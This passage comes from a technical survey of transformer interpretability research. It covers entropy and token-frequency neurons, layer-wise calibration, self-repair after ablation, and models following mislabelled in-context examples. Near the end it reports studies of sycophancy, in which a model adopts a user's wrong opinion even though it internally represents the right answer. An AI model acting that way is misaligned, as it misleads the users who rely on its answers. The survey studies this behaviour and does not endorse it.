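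Stolfo and colleagues also traced what activates the neuron. They forced selected induction heads to attend only to the first token of the text, which effectively switches them off. Switching off one head in the sixth layer substantially reduced the neuron's activation. Switching off two others on their own made little difference, but with all three off, the activation fell almost to its level in the first half. This is causal evidence that detecting a repetition leads the neuron to lower confidence. They found consistent results on natural repetitions in web text.

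In the artificial texts, as on the name task, the copied token is always right, so lowering confidence can only hurt. It may help when natural text departs from an earlier passage. On ordinary web text, neuron 11.2378 slightly increased the loss when the model was right and prevented large losses when it was confidently wrong. For instance, after "Mes", the model confidently but wrongly predicted "otherapy", and the neuron reduced the resulting loss.

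### Neurons that follow token frequency

Stolfo and colleagues also found *token-frequency neurons*, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. Without any information from the context, a model's best prediction is to give each token a probability equal to its overall frequency. A neuron could therefore adjust the output for uncertainty by moving it towards these frequencies. They ran their main experiments on Pythia 410M, whose training data is public, so they could calculate the frequencies directly. The model's output was closer to these frequencies at positions where its entropy was higher.

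To isolate this effect, they took the logarithm of every token's frequency and subtracted the mean, which gives a direction $v$ in the space of logits. They ablated a neuron, turning the logits $l$ into $l'$, and then restored the original component along $v$:

$$\tilde l = l' + \frac{l\cdot v - l'\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,v.$$

Any remaining change in loss did not come from the frequency direction. For example, three tokens might have $v=(1,0,-1)$ and normal logits of $(2,1,0)$. If ablation changes the logits to $(3,1,-1)$, the correction restores them exactly, so the neuron acted only along the frequency direction. If ablation gives $(3,1,0)$ instead, the corrected logits are $(2.5,1,0.5)$, and part of the effect remains.

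For five neurons in the last layer of Pythia 410M, restoring the frequency component removed a large part of ablation's effect on the loss. Ablating some token-frequency neurons changed the output's distance from the overall token frequencies about as much as ablating some entropy neurons did. Stolfo and colleagues also found token-frequency neurons in GPT-2 small and Pythia 1B.

One of them, neuron 23.417, makes the model less confident by lowering the logits of common tokens and raising those of rare ones. This works when the model already favours common tokens too strongly. For example, if one token is ten times as frequent as another but the model gives it a hundred times the probability, lowering the common token's logit brings the output closer to the overall frequencies.

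Unlike entropy neurons, token-frequency neurons change different logits by different amounts, so they can alter the ranking. A large enough change could put a rare token ahead of a common one even if nothing in the context favoured the rare token.

### Whether the late layers improve calibration

Both kinds of neuron can limit the damage from confident mistakes, but this alone does not show that they improve calibration. As with copy suppression, lowering confidence improves calibration only if the model was overconfident. Stolfo and colleagues acknowledge that entropy and distance from token frequencies are rough proxies for confidence.

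Studies of calibration usually report the *expected calibration error* (ECE). It sorts $N$ predictions into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share that were correct:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{accuracy}_m-\mathrm{confidence}_m\big|,$$

where $n_m$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$. If a model is 90% confident in every answer and right 70% of the time, its ECE is 0.2. A low ECE does not make a readout useful. One that always gives each of four options a probability of 25% is perfectly calibrated if it is right a quarter of the time.

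Layer-by-layer studies also differ in what they count as confidence. Suppose a middle layer gives A a probability of 70% and B 30%, but the model's final answer is B, which is correct. A study that scores the layer's top answer would record 70% confidence in a wrong answer, while one that scores the model's final answer would record 30% confidence in a correct one. A classifier trained on the layer's vector might give an 80% chance that the final answer is correct, even though the layer's readout ranks A first.

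Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, decoded each layer's answer and confidence with the logit lens. They tested the 32-layer Phi-2 on MMLU. Accuracy was near chance until about layer 22 and levelled off by layer 26, but calibration error kept rising until about layer 28 and then fell towards the output. The model therefore seems to become overconfident after it has settled on its answers, then correct this over the last few layers. They report similar trends in Llama-3-8B, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. The pattern was clearest on knowledge questions. On reasoning tasks, accuracy rose more gradually, which made changes in calibration harder to separate from changes in ability.

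The finding is consistent with late components reducing overconfidence, but it does not identify them, and part of the overconfidence could come from the logit lens. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* used the tuned lens and found that the probability of the final token followed much the same path across layers whether the model was certain or uncertain. This is little evidence of a special late correction for uncertain answers, but a tuned lens can hide a late drop in probability that occurs in most contexts.

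Joshi and colleagues also tested the null space by removing the smallest 5%, 10% or 15% of the unembedding's singular values. Accuracy barely changed, and calibration error rose in some cases and fell in others. They conclude that the null space plays only a supporting role. But this test cannot rule out a large role for entropy neurons, because those neurons lengthen the vector before normalization, which shrinks the logits just as much even if the unembedding then discards the null space completely.

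In a further experiment, they averaged the directions of the updates in Phi-2's last three layers and added a small multiple of the average to the stream. This lowered the calibration error without reducing accuracy. A direction calculated from humanities questions also worked on other subjects and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. It did not carry over to Mistral or Llama-2. Adding any sufficiently long vector can lower confidence through normalization, so the direction matters only if it works better than random vectors of the same length.

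Intervening on attention heads can also change calibration. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) did this in Llama, Mistral and Gemma models and improved calibration on SciQ, a set of science questions. This does not show that heads normally regulate calibration.

### Better signals before the last layer

The effect of the late layers on calibration depends on the language. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, compared calibration across languages in eight model families, using the probability that each layer gives to the model's *final* answer. In English, calibration improved steadily up to the last layer. In most other languages, it was best somewhat earlier, from about layer 24 of 32 in Llama 3 and layer 26 of 32 in the multilingual model Aya, and then got worse. Using layer 29 of Llama 3 instead of the last layer reduced the calibration error by more than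 13 percentage points for German and more than 16 for Hindi.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that training mostly on English adapts the last layers to English output and makes them less suited to other languages, but the evidence is correlational. At its final layer, Llama 3 is underconfident on average outside English, with a mean confidence of 34.5% and an accuracy of 41.2%, whereas Aya is overconfident in all languages, including English. An excessive late drop in confidence could explain the result for Llama 3 but not the one for Aya.

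The steady improvement in English also seems to conflict with the late overconfidence that Joshi and colleagues found. The different definitions of confidence can explain only part of this, because they coincide once a layer's top answer matches the final one. The decoding may also contribute, since the formula that Zhou and colleagues give multiplies each intermediate vector by the unembedding without first normalizing the vector. If their code does the same, the vector's length affects how confident each layer appears.

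Their calibration errors also need caution. For Mistral in Bengali, they report an accuracy of 0.1%, an ECE of 49.7% and a *Brier score* of 11.7%. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness, with correct answers counted as 1 and wrong ones as 0. Under the standard definition, the ECE cannot exceed the square root of the Brier score, which is 34% here. The reported ECE would be consistent with an average that weights all bins equally, regardless of how many predictions each contains.

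The Brier score gives weaker support than the ECE for using a single intermediate layer. On a 15-language version of MMLU, switching Llama 3 from its final layer to the best single layer cut the ECE from 22.4% to 14.3%, but the Brier score only from 23.0% to 22.8%. On Belebele, a reading test, the same change made Aya's Brier score slightly worse. Averaging several layers chosen separately for each language improved the Brier score in both models on both tests. Intermediate layers therefore contain useful information about confidence, though some of this gain may come from the averaging itself.

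A trained classifier can also estimate whether an answer is correct without using the layer's next-token probabilities. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) asked models how likely they were to be right, both before and after they answered. Kale then trained a linear probe at every eighth layer to predict whether the answer was correct from the vector at the end of the confidence prompt. In five open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, the best probes were better calibrated than the models' stated confidence on factual and logical questions, with an ECE 0.17–0.20 lower.

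The probes were usually best calibrated around layers 16 to 24, and their calibration often got worse near the output. The relative depth of these layers differs between models, since layer 24 is three quarters of the way through Llama-3.1-8B but less than halfway through Qwen3-32B. A probe also learns its own weights and scale of confidence. If information about correctness becomes harder for a linear probe to extract, the probe's calibration can get worse in the same layers where the model's next-token probabilities become better calibrated.

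## Later components that compensate for a removed one

When researchers remove an attention head that raises a token's score, the score often falls by less than the head had been adding, because later components compensate. Suppression explains part of this self-repair. Some later components lower the token's score in response to the head, and they lower it less when the head is gone. This part of the effect doesn't require transformers to keep backups for their heads, which would be strange because no head goes missing in normal use.

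### Measuring the repair

Rushing and Nanda, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, compare two changes that follow an ablation. One is the change in the head's own direct effect on the correct token, and the other is the change in that token's final logit:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\mathrm{DE}_{\text{head}}.$$

In a hypothetical example, a head adds 2.0 to the correct token's logit. Ablating the head removes that 2.0, but the logit falls by only 0.6. The self-repair is −0.6 − (−2.0) = 1.4.

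| Contribution to the logit (invented) | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablated head | +2.0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| Later MLP | −1.2 | −0.5 | +0.7 |
| Later head | +0.1 | +0.4 | +0.3 |
| All other components | +10.1 | +10.1 | 0 |
| Change in normalization | | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Final logit | 11.0 | 10.4 | −0.6 |

The first four rows use the normalization divisor from the intact run, and their values after the ablation add up to 10.0. But the stream vector is shorter after the ablation, so the actual divisor is smaller. This makes every logit 4% larger, and the final value is 10.4.

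The changes in the MLP and the later head both count as repair. After the ablation, the MLP lowers the token's logit less than it did before, while the later head, which previously had little effect on the logit, now raises it.

The formula can also give a negative number for a helpful head, if ablating it lowers the correct token's logit by more than the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda regard this as breakage, because later components relied on the head and work less well without it.

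### The Hydra effect in factual recall

McGrath and colleagues used resample ablation on whole layers of their 32-layer Chinchilla model and tracked how every later layer's direct effect on the model's top token changed. They tested 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For most prompts and layers, the ablation did less damage than the loss of the layer's direct effect alone would cause. One would expect at least that much damage, since ablating a layer may also disrupt later layers.

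In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then raised the top token's logit more than it had before. The other attention layers hardly changed. The researchers named this compensation the *Hydra effect*, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one.

Many of the late MLP layers, by contrast, lowered the top token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation. McGrath and colleagues call this *erasure*. The prompts ask for facts that the model can recall correctly, so erasure must usually raise the loss on them, as L10H7 does on the name task. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether erasure improves calibration on a wider range of text.

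At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The size of a layer's direct effect best predicted the size of the compensation at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance. The 92% measures how predictable the compensation was, not how much of the loss was restored, so a network that restored exactly a tenth of every loss would score 100%.

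Attention accounted for more of the compensation when the ablated layer was early. By layer 23, where compensation was most predictable, almost all of it came from weaker suppression by MLPs.

Self-repair can arise in models trained without dropout, such as Chinchilla. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout causes networks to develop backup components. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself may occasionally break components and so favor networks that still work without them.

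### Self-repair on ordinary text

Factual prompts are a narrow test, and removing a whole layer is a large change, so Rushing and Nanda ablated single attention heads on ordinary text. They tested Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training data and ran similar tests on other Pythia models, GPT-2 and Llama-7B. Since most heads have a large direct effect on only a few tokens, they averaged each head's results over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was greatest. The models compensated for the loss of many late heads, but on average only partly.

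Self-repair was very uneven. For the same head, the network might make up for almost none of the loss on one token and more than all of it on the next. In the second case, removing a helpful head improved the prediction. For some heads in Pythia-410M, the direct effect had no clear relationship to how much ablating the head worsened the prediction. Rushing and Nanda concluded that a single mechanism was unlikely to explain self-repair, and identified two that contribute to it.

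### Repair through normalization

The first mechanism needs no later head or neuron. Let $S$ and $S'$ be the final normalization's divisors before and after the ablation. If nothing else responds, the logit changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}_{\text{head}}.$$

When the divisor shrinks, the first term is positive for a token with a positive logit. With a logit of 11, a lost direct effect of 2 and a ratio of 1.04, the logit changes by 0.44 − 2.08 = −1.64, so normalization alone restores 0.36 of the lost 2.

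The divisor tends to shrink because a head that strongly promotes a token often writes in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, which promotes the same token. Removing the head's output shortens the stream vector, and replacing it with an output from unrelated text rarely restores the vector's length.

In Pythia-160M, the attention and MLP parts of each layer run in parallel, so only the final normalization comes after the last attention layer. Any compensation for a head removed from that layer must therefore come from the normalization's divisor. Rushing and Nanda ablated head L11H2 on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. The divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Zeroing the output of another head in the same layer, which their text calls L11H10 and their caption calls L11H0, sometimes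 raised the correct token's logit even though the head had also been raising it.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization repairs about 30% of a head's direct effect. Elsewhere they describe the figure as a share of the repair, which is a different quantity. In the invented example, normalization's 0.4 is 20% of the head's direct effect but 29% of the repair. The estimate also depends on limiting each token's share to between 0 and 100%, because a few extreme values would otherwise dominate the average. Rushing and Nanda therefore take it as a sign that normalization matters, not as a precise measurement.

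### Neurons that subtract less

The second mechanism is the erasure that McGrath and colleagues had found in whole MLP layers. To trace it to individual neurons, Rushing and Nanda ablated head L10H11 in Pythia-160M and examined the tokens where the last MLP layer compensated most. On each token, they picked the neuron that contributed most to the compensation. This neuron had usually been lowering the correct token's logit and lowered it less after the ablation, even though the layer as a whole mostly raised that logit. They call this *anti-erasure*. Erasure here means lowering a token's logit, whereas Kearney's erasure neurons remove the direction they read.

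Picking the neuron whose contribution rose most favours neurons that started low, which may partly explain the negative starting values. But it equally favours neurons that ended high, and the selected neurons typically stayed below zero, as expected if they were still suppressing the token but less strongly.

A few neurons often accounted for much of the compensation. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, a single neuron made up for 10% of the direct effect of head L30H8 in more than 40% of cases. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 40% of the neurons in a final layer also changed by small but noticeable amounts, but these changes largely cancelled out.

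The neurons involved also varied with the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten for repair on more than 16% of tokens. This would make sense if they are suppression neurons, because each suppression neuron lowers the scores of only one set of related tokens.

### Backup name movers and weaker copy suppression

The best-known candidates for components that compensate for a removed one come from the name task. When Wang and colleagues removed the three name mover heads in GPT-2 small, other heads, which they called *backup name movers*, began to copy the correct name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the ablation in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. The correct name's lead over the other name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backups to this lead rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

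To check that the backups' response matters, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers again while holding the backups' outputs at their normal values. The lead fell by 0.57 more than it had when the backups could respond. This is about half of the 1.11 that the backups had gained, presumably because other components compensated for the backups' missing response.

Weaker copy suppression also contributes to the repair. McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers and found that the two copy-suppressing heads, L10H7 and L11H10, accounted for 39% of the total increase in later heads' direct contributions. Without the name movers, "Mary" is a weaker prediction, so the two heads attend to it less and suppress it less, rather than taking over the name movers' work.

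Backup heads attend less to a name when the name movers are copying it and more when the name movers are removed, and they raise the logit of whatever name they attend to. It is unclear which part of the name movers' output they respond to. When McDougall and colleagues removed the name's unembedding direction from that output, most backup heads behaved much as before, so some other part of it must control them.

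"Backup" may also be a misleading name. Rushing and Nanda observed these heads copying names in the intact model on more general text. When they gave the backup heads the version of the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads began to copy the name. These heads therefore seem to be ordinary copying heads that copy less when an earlier head has already copied the name.

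Heads that suppress copied words can also compensate for each other. If L10H7 is removed, a copied word stays more likely, so L11H10 has more to suppress. McDougall and colleagues found that this interaction explains up to half of L10H7's indirect effect on the loss.

### Repair as the release of an opposing push

Rushing and Nanda suggest that iterative inference would make self-repair unsurprising. If each layer reduces the error in a draft prediction held in the residual stream, a layer will correct more when an earlier one has corrected less. Head L21H1 in GPT-2 medium responds to its own output in this way. Its direct effect fell when Rushing and Nanda added three times that output to its input. But some heads' direct effects rose instead, and Rushing and Nanda saw no clear repair of induction heads.

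Erasure can occur without a draft and a correction. In an example adapted from their paper, a head adds $x$ to a token's logit and a later MLP responds by subtracting $0.7x$, so together they contribute $0.3x$. Ablating the head also removes the MLP's response, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. The formula counts the difference between this drop and the head's direct effect of $x$ as a repair of $0.7x$, but the network hasn't restored anything. The head's net contribution was always $0.3x$, and its direct effect overstated this by leaving out the MLP's response.

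Spare heads would support the view that many components work towards the same prediction. A released push is evidence that some components oppose each other in the intact network, with one raising a token's score and another cancelling most of the increase. This opposition contradicts the confidence version of steady refinement when the token is the top prediction, but it is compatible with the loss version if earlier layers tend to raise the score too far.

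Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general is the release of responses that are already active. They asked four models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families whether statements were true, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed in one detail. In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for slightly more than half the total effect on the answer.

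They then varied the strength $\lambda$ of the signal in the core neurons. At $\lambda=1$ a neuron has its normal value, at $\lambda=-1$ it has its value on the paired statement, and at $\lambda=0$ it is halfway between the two. For each of 81 other directions that the core can influence, most of them the outputs of single neurons, they measured the contribution to the right answer and fitted a straight line:

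$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

The contributions changed almost in proportion to the core's signal, whereas a backup component that switches on when the core fails should stay level until the signal drops below some threshold. The slope $\gamma$ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 directions and negative for 52, so these 52 contributed more as the core's signal weakened. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at two others, with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. McGrath and colleagues had also found roughly linear compensation in Chinchilla.

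The law also explains how a component that normally opposes the right answer can come to support it. For example, a hypothetical neuron with an own contribution of 0 and a slope of −1 contributes −1 normally, 0 when the core carries no signal, and +1 when the signal is reversed. With the signal reversed, the neuron supports the right answer because it still opposes the core, which now favours the wrong one.

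A negative slope does not imply a negative contribution, though. On the name task, Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could test followed the law, all with negative slopes. But the backups that Gong and colleagues measured already contributed +0.57 in the intact model, so as a group they were not suppressing the correct name. The ablation removed something that had limited their contribution.

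This evidence comes from one true-or-false task and one circuit in GPT-2 small. Ahmad and colleagues also selected the 81 directions for raising or lowering words related to truth, so the proportion with negative slopes is not an estimate for the whole network.

### Layers that oppose each other in intact models

Components also oppose each other in unaltered models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues compared the updates that different layers make to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens (*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, 2026). In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer's update pointed partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Updates from layers further apart did not oppose each other on average.

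One experiment tested whether the second layer was reacting to the first by changing the strength of the first layer's update in the second layer's input. Doubling the update made the second layer oppose it more. Removing it could even make the second layer write in the same direction as the missing update, particularly early in the network, which resembles self-repair. The second layer's response was again close to linear.

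Along the directions where the first layer wrote most, the second layer tended either to cancel a change almost completely or to strengthen it by about half. Patrawala and colleagues propose that one layer adds several candidate features and the next removes those that do not fit the context, but they did not test this idea.

The pattern is strongest in the first two thirds of the network, so it is not mainly a late-layer effect. It is absent in GPT-2 and Phi, so it cannot explain the backup heads in GPT-2 small. It concerns directions in the residual stream, which need not affect any token's logit. The pattern is evidence against the idea that each layer simply builds on the last, but the average loss could still fall at every layer.

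### How much of the effect ablation creates

An ablation can put a network into a state that no input would produce. Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that self-repair was intentional, but the normalization result made them more cautious, because repair through normalization seems to be a side effect of the change in the vector's length. They advise avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalization's divisor fixed.

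Ahmad and colleagues also point out that the same ablation can have opposite effects on different inputs. Suppose a core neuron has the value 5 on a true statement and 4 on its false partner. Setting it to zero on the true statement moves it far past 4, to $\lambda=-9$ on their scale. Setting it to zero on the false statement moves it further away from 5, to $\lambda=+9$, which greatly strengthens the signal for the right answer. Mean ablation comes close to $\lambda=0$ on average, but it can land far from 0 when a pair's two values are close together. Ablations of uncontrolled strength may therefore explain some of the unevenness that Rushing and Nanda found.

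The method of intervention probably also affects how much repair comes from normalization. In an audit of their true-or-false task, Ahmad and colleagues attributed at most 4.5% of the response to normalization. Removing a whole head tends to shorten the residual stream vector, but they changed the signal in one or two neurons, which does not necessarily shorten it.

Gong and colleagues tested whether other ablations of the same size also trigger self-repair, as they should if it is just a reaction to any disturbance. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and how far they shifted the output. After ablating the name movers or a matched set, they ranked the remaining heads by how much more important they had become. When they removed the name movers, a known backup outranked another head 94% of the time, compared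 with about 40% for the matched sets and 50% for chance. Holding the normalization's divisor fixed raised the 94% to 98%.

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports a similar result for a vision model. The experiment compared ordinary ablations with disturbances of the same size that were unrelated to what the removed block computed. Compensation depended on the block's content, not on the size of the disturbance.

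Outside the name task, it is harder to predict which heads will compensate. Gong and colleagues tested their ranking on twelve further cases from four kinds of circuit, measuring repair by how much performance fell when they kept a head from responding. The ranking agreed with the measured repair in eleven cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, the heads selected by the ranking helped a partial circuit reproduce the full model's response better than random heads did, but they did better than the model's next-strongest induction heads in only five.

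## Right answers overturned when the prompt contains false examples

A language model can pick up a classification task from a few labelled examples in its prompt, but if the labels are wrong, its own answers tend to become wrong too. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, followed this effect layer by layer and found that intermediate layers often classified better than the output did. They called this pattern *overthinking*, a term from research on networks that can stop before their last layer. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) instead uses the word for reasoning models that keep writing out steps after reaching the right answer.

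### Correct and permuted labels

Halawi and colleagues tested 11 models on 14 text-classification datasets covering sentiment, hate speech, paraphrase, logical inference and topic. The models were GPT2-XL, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX-20B, four Pythia models, Llama2-7B, and instruction-tuned versions of the first three. For each model and dataset, they sampled 1,000 prompts with up to 40 examples each. They kept every label correct in one condition and permuted the labels in a cycle in the other, so that each class had the same wrong label throughout a prompt. For instance, every business story might be labeled "Sports" and every sports story "World".

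Models often lean towards one label whatever the input, which makes plain accuracy noisy. Halawi and colleagues therefore measured *calibrated accuracy*, which is unrelated to whether a model's confidence matches its correctness. With two classes, an answer counts as right if the correct label's probability is above that label's median over the dataset. With $K$ classes, the threshold is the $(K-1)/K$ quantile. Suppose that on a balanced dataset, a readout gives "True" a probability of 0.8 on every true item and 0.7 on every false one. It always ranks "True" first, so its plain accuracy is 50%. But the median probability of "True" is 0.75, which separates the true items from the false ones, so its calibrated accuracy is 100%.

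Calibrated accuracy can drop without any change in the top-ranked token, so a drop does not always indicate a reversal. In GPT-J, the late drop also appeared without calibration on most datasets, though the early readouts were noisier and sometimes no better than chance.

With 40 examples, GPT-J's final accuracy was 28 points lower with permuted labels than with correct ones. The gap was 15 points when the labels were random and 12 points when half of them were correct. On datasets with more than two labels, GPT-J chose the label that the permutation assigned about twice as often after 40 examples as after none, so it was learning the pattern in the false examples.

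### Critical layers

At early layers, accuracy was similar whether the examples were correct or not. At what Halawi and colleagues call the *critical layers*, it began to rise with correct examples and fall with false ones. They locate this divergence at the layer where the accuracy gap first reaches half its final size. That was between layers 13 and 14 of 28 in GPT-J on all but two datasets, at layer 9 of 32 in Pythia-6.9B, and between layers 13 and 17 of 32 in Llama2-7B. The divergence therefore begins near the middle of the network or earlier.

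The table gives average accuracy over the 14 datasets, in percent. "Early readout" is the logit-lens readout at the layer named in the first column. The last two columns show the output's accuracy after zeroing only the attention heads or only the MLPs beyond that layer.

| Model and layer | Labels | Output | Early readout | No late attention | No late MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, 30 of 48 | Permuted | 42.0 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 42.9 |
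| | Correct | 54.2 | 53.7 | 54.1 | 52.5 |
| GPT-J, 16 of 28 | Permuted | 37.4 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 38.0 |
| | Correct | 65.5 | 64.0 | 64.5 | 65.8 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B, 32 of 44 | Permuted | 45.2 | 46.1 | 44.4 | 44.8 |
| | Correct | 61.7 | 62.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |

Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points. With permuted labels, the early readout's 10-point advantage in GPT-J is clear, but its advantage of less than 1 point in GPT-NeoX could be noise.

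The best-performing layer also varied. For each of the 11 models, Halawi and colleagues name a layer whose readout beat the model's final output on 11 to 16 of the 16 tasks (the 14 datasets and two toy tasks). This was layer 5 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 36 in GPT2-XL, although they use layer 30 for GPT2-XL in the averages above. If they picked these layers after seeing the results, the counts exaggerate the benefit of stopping early.

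GPT-J's 37.4% is about the same as chance, which averages 37% across datasets with 2 to 14 labels. A model that followed the permutation perfectly would score close to zero. On average, then, GPT-J's later layers remove the right answer's advantage without fully replacing the right answer with the demonstrated one. The 10-point fall means that at least one answer in ten changed from right to wrong after layer 16.

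Halawi and colleagues started from the conjecture that the model encodes the right answer internally but outputs the wrong one. The results only partly support this. At layer 16, GPT-J's accuracy was already 16 points lower with permuted labels than with correct ones, which is more than half of the final gap.

Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment with the tuned lens on BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, for which the logit lens works badly. When the prompt contained false examples, accuracy on SICK, an inference task with three labels, peaked at about 40–45% in an early layer and fell to chance at the output. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on using the logit lens. The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's output on ordinary text, where long runs of mislabelled examples are presumably rare, so its training gives it little basis for predicting the late fall.

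### False induction heads

Halawi and colleagues suspected that attention caused the errors, because a layer can use the false labels only by attending to the earlier examples. In GPT-J, zeroing the attention heads after layer 16 recovered almost as much accuracy as dropping those layers, while zeroing the MLPs recovered less than 1 point. The difference was smaller in GPT2-XL, and neither ablation helped in GPT-NeoX.

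They then looked for individual heads that copy false labels from similar examples. When the model has to classify "beet", such a head attends to the wrong label "sport" after "tomato", "garlic" and "kale". To find these heads, they gave each head $h$ a *prefix-matching score*. With $a_i$ for the head's attention to the label of example $i$ and $K$ for the number of labels,

$$\mathrm{PM}^h=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{same class}} a_i\;-\;\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{other classes}} a_i .$$

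Suppose there are three classes, and a head puts 60% of its attention on labels from the same class and a total of 20% on labels from the other two. Its score is $0.6-0.2/2=0.5$. A head that attends equally to every label scores zero if the classes are balanced. Scores were low in early layers and rose around the critical layers.

Halawi and colleagues called the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total, *false induction heads*. They chose these heads using only a toy dataset of plants, sports and animals, then tested them on the 14 real datasets. Setting the five heads to zero closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and permuted labels on average, with little loss of accuracy when the labels were correct. Removing five random heads barely helped and sometimes widened the gap. When only half of the labels were wrong, removing the false induction heads closed just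 15% of the gap.

Halawi and colleagues chose the heads on one dataset and tested them on others, so this is good evidence that the heads contribute to the effect. A stricter control would have used random heads from the same late layers, since any five late-layer heads might matter more than five from anywhere in the network. The 61% of the gap that remained may come from heads the score missed, or from damage done by zero ablation, as Halawi and colleagues note. Self-repair could also hide part of the five heads' contribution.

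To interpret each head's output, the researchers passed it by itself through the normalization and unembedding. On the toy dataset, the five heads raised the false label's logit relative to the correct label's by 6.5 on average, compared with −0.04 for random sets of five. Normalizing a head's output by itself inflates its size, so 6.5 is not the heads' direct effect in an actual run. Because the score is a difference between two logits, it also doesn't show whether the heads promote the false label or suppress the correct one.

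### Whether following the examples is an error

Language models are trained to predict what comes next in a text. After 40 consistently mislabelled examples, the most likely next label is another wrong one. As with other late-layer reversals, switching from the true label to the demonstrated one lowers the average loss if enough such texts continue their pattern. A fall in accuracy in the late layers on these prompts is therefore compatible with steady refinement, when refinement is measured by loss.

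In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues treated the same behaviour as an ability. They flipped every label in the examples for several tasks with two possible labels. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the model had learned the reversed labels. Accuracy changed little in smaller models and fell only to about chance in the GPT-3 models they tested, as it did on average in GPT-J. Smaller models in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) likewise gave the wrong label shown in the examples only about half the time on two sentiment tasks.

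Late layers can also use examples that look false to produce the answer the prompt calls for. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, gave models sums such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5" followed by "3+3=", where the expected answer is 7. In Gemma-2 9B they found six attention heads responsible for adding the extra 1, five of them in the last quarter of the network. After 16 examples, the model gave the expected answer on 86% of these prompts. When they replaced the six heads' outputs with those from ordinary addition, the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads had little effect.

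Several heads contribute to adding one. One head in the group of six raises the logit of the incremented number, while a weaker head outside that group lowers the logit of the original number. On this task, suppressing the initial answer is part of computing the expected answer.

The same six heads also helped when the examples answered each multiple-choice question with the letter after the correct one, a setup close to a permuted-label prompt. Ye and colleagues describe both experiments as two-step tasks, in which the model first works out the usual answer and then applies a rule learned from the examples. They warn that disabling false induction heads might damage useful abilities. They are arguing by analogy, since they did not test the five GPT-J heads on other tasks.

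Halawi and colleagues considered whether the model learns new names for the classes. They argued that if it does, meaningless labels should produce the same trajectories as wrong ones. When they replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" on a film-review task, accuracy under false examples still fell in later layers, but stopping early no longer gave accuracy above chance. They concluded that the truth of the labels matters.

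Another possible explanation for the result is that early layers rely on the ordinary meaning of the label words, which "A" and "B" lack, while later layers add the mapping found in the examples. A test of 15 prompt formats for the same task suggests the same. Accuracy rose and then fell in ten formats, all with labels such as "Positive" or "good", but not in four formats whose labels were yes and no, true and false, or numbers. In the remaining format, accuracy was low even with correct examples.

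Following the examples is an error if the user wants the truth. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) argues that updating on claims in the prompt is not bad in itself, and that a model fails when it gives a claim more weight than its support warrants. Forty consistent labels are strong evidence of how a text will continue, but no evidence that a hostile film review is positive. "Overthinking" is a fair name for the fall in truthful answers, but it wrongly suggests that the later layers are malfunctioning.

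The pattern also seems to depend on how the prompt misleads. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), a user stated a wrong opinion before Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered a multiple-choice question. Around layers 16 to 19, the readouts diverged from those for prompts without an opinion, but the model did not strongly prefer the right answer before that. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) looked for a late override in Llama-3.1-70B by comparing questions on which the model agreed with a wrong opinion with those on which it did not. The difference between the two groups was largest at the final layer, with no earlier peak.

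### Early exit and its cost

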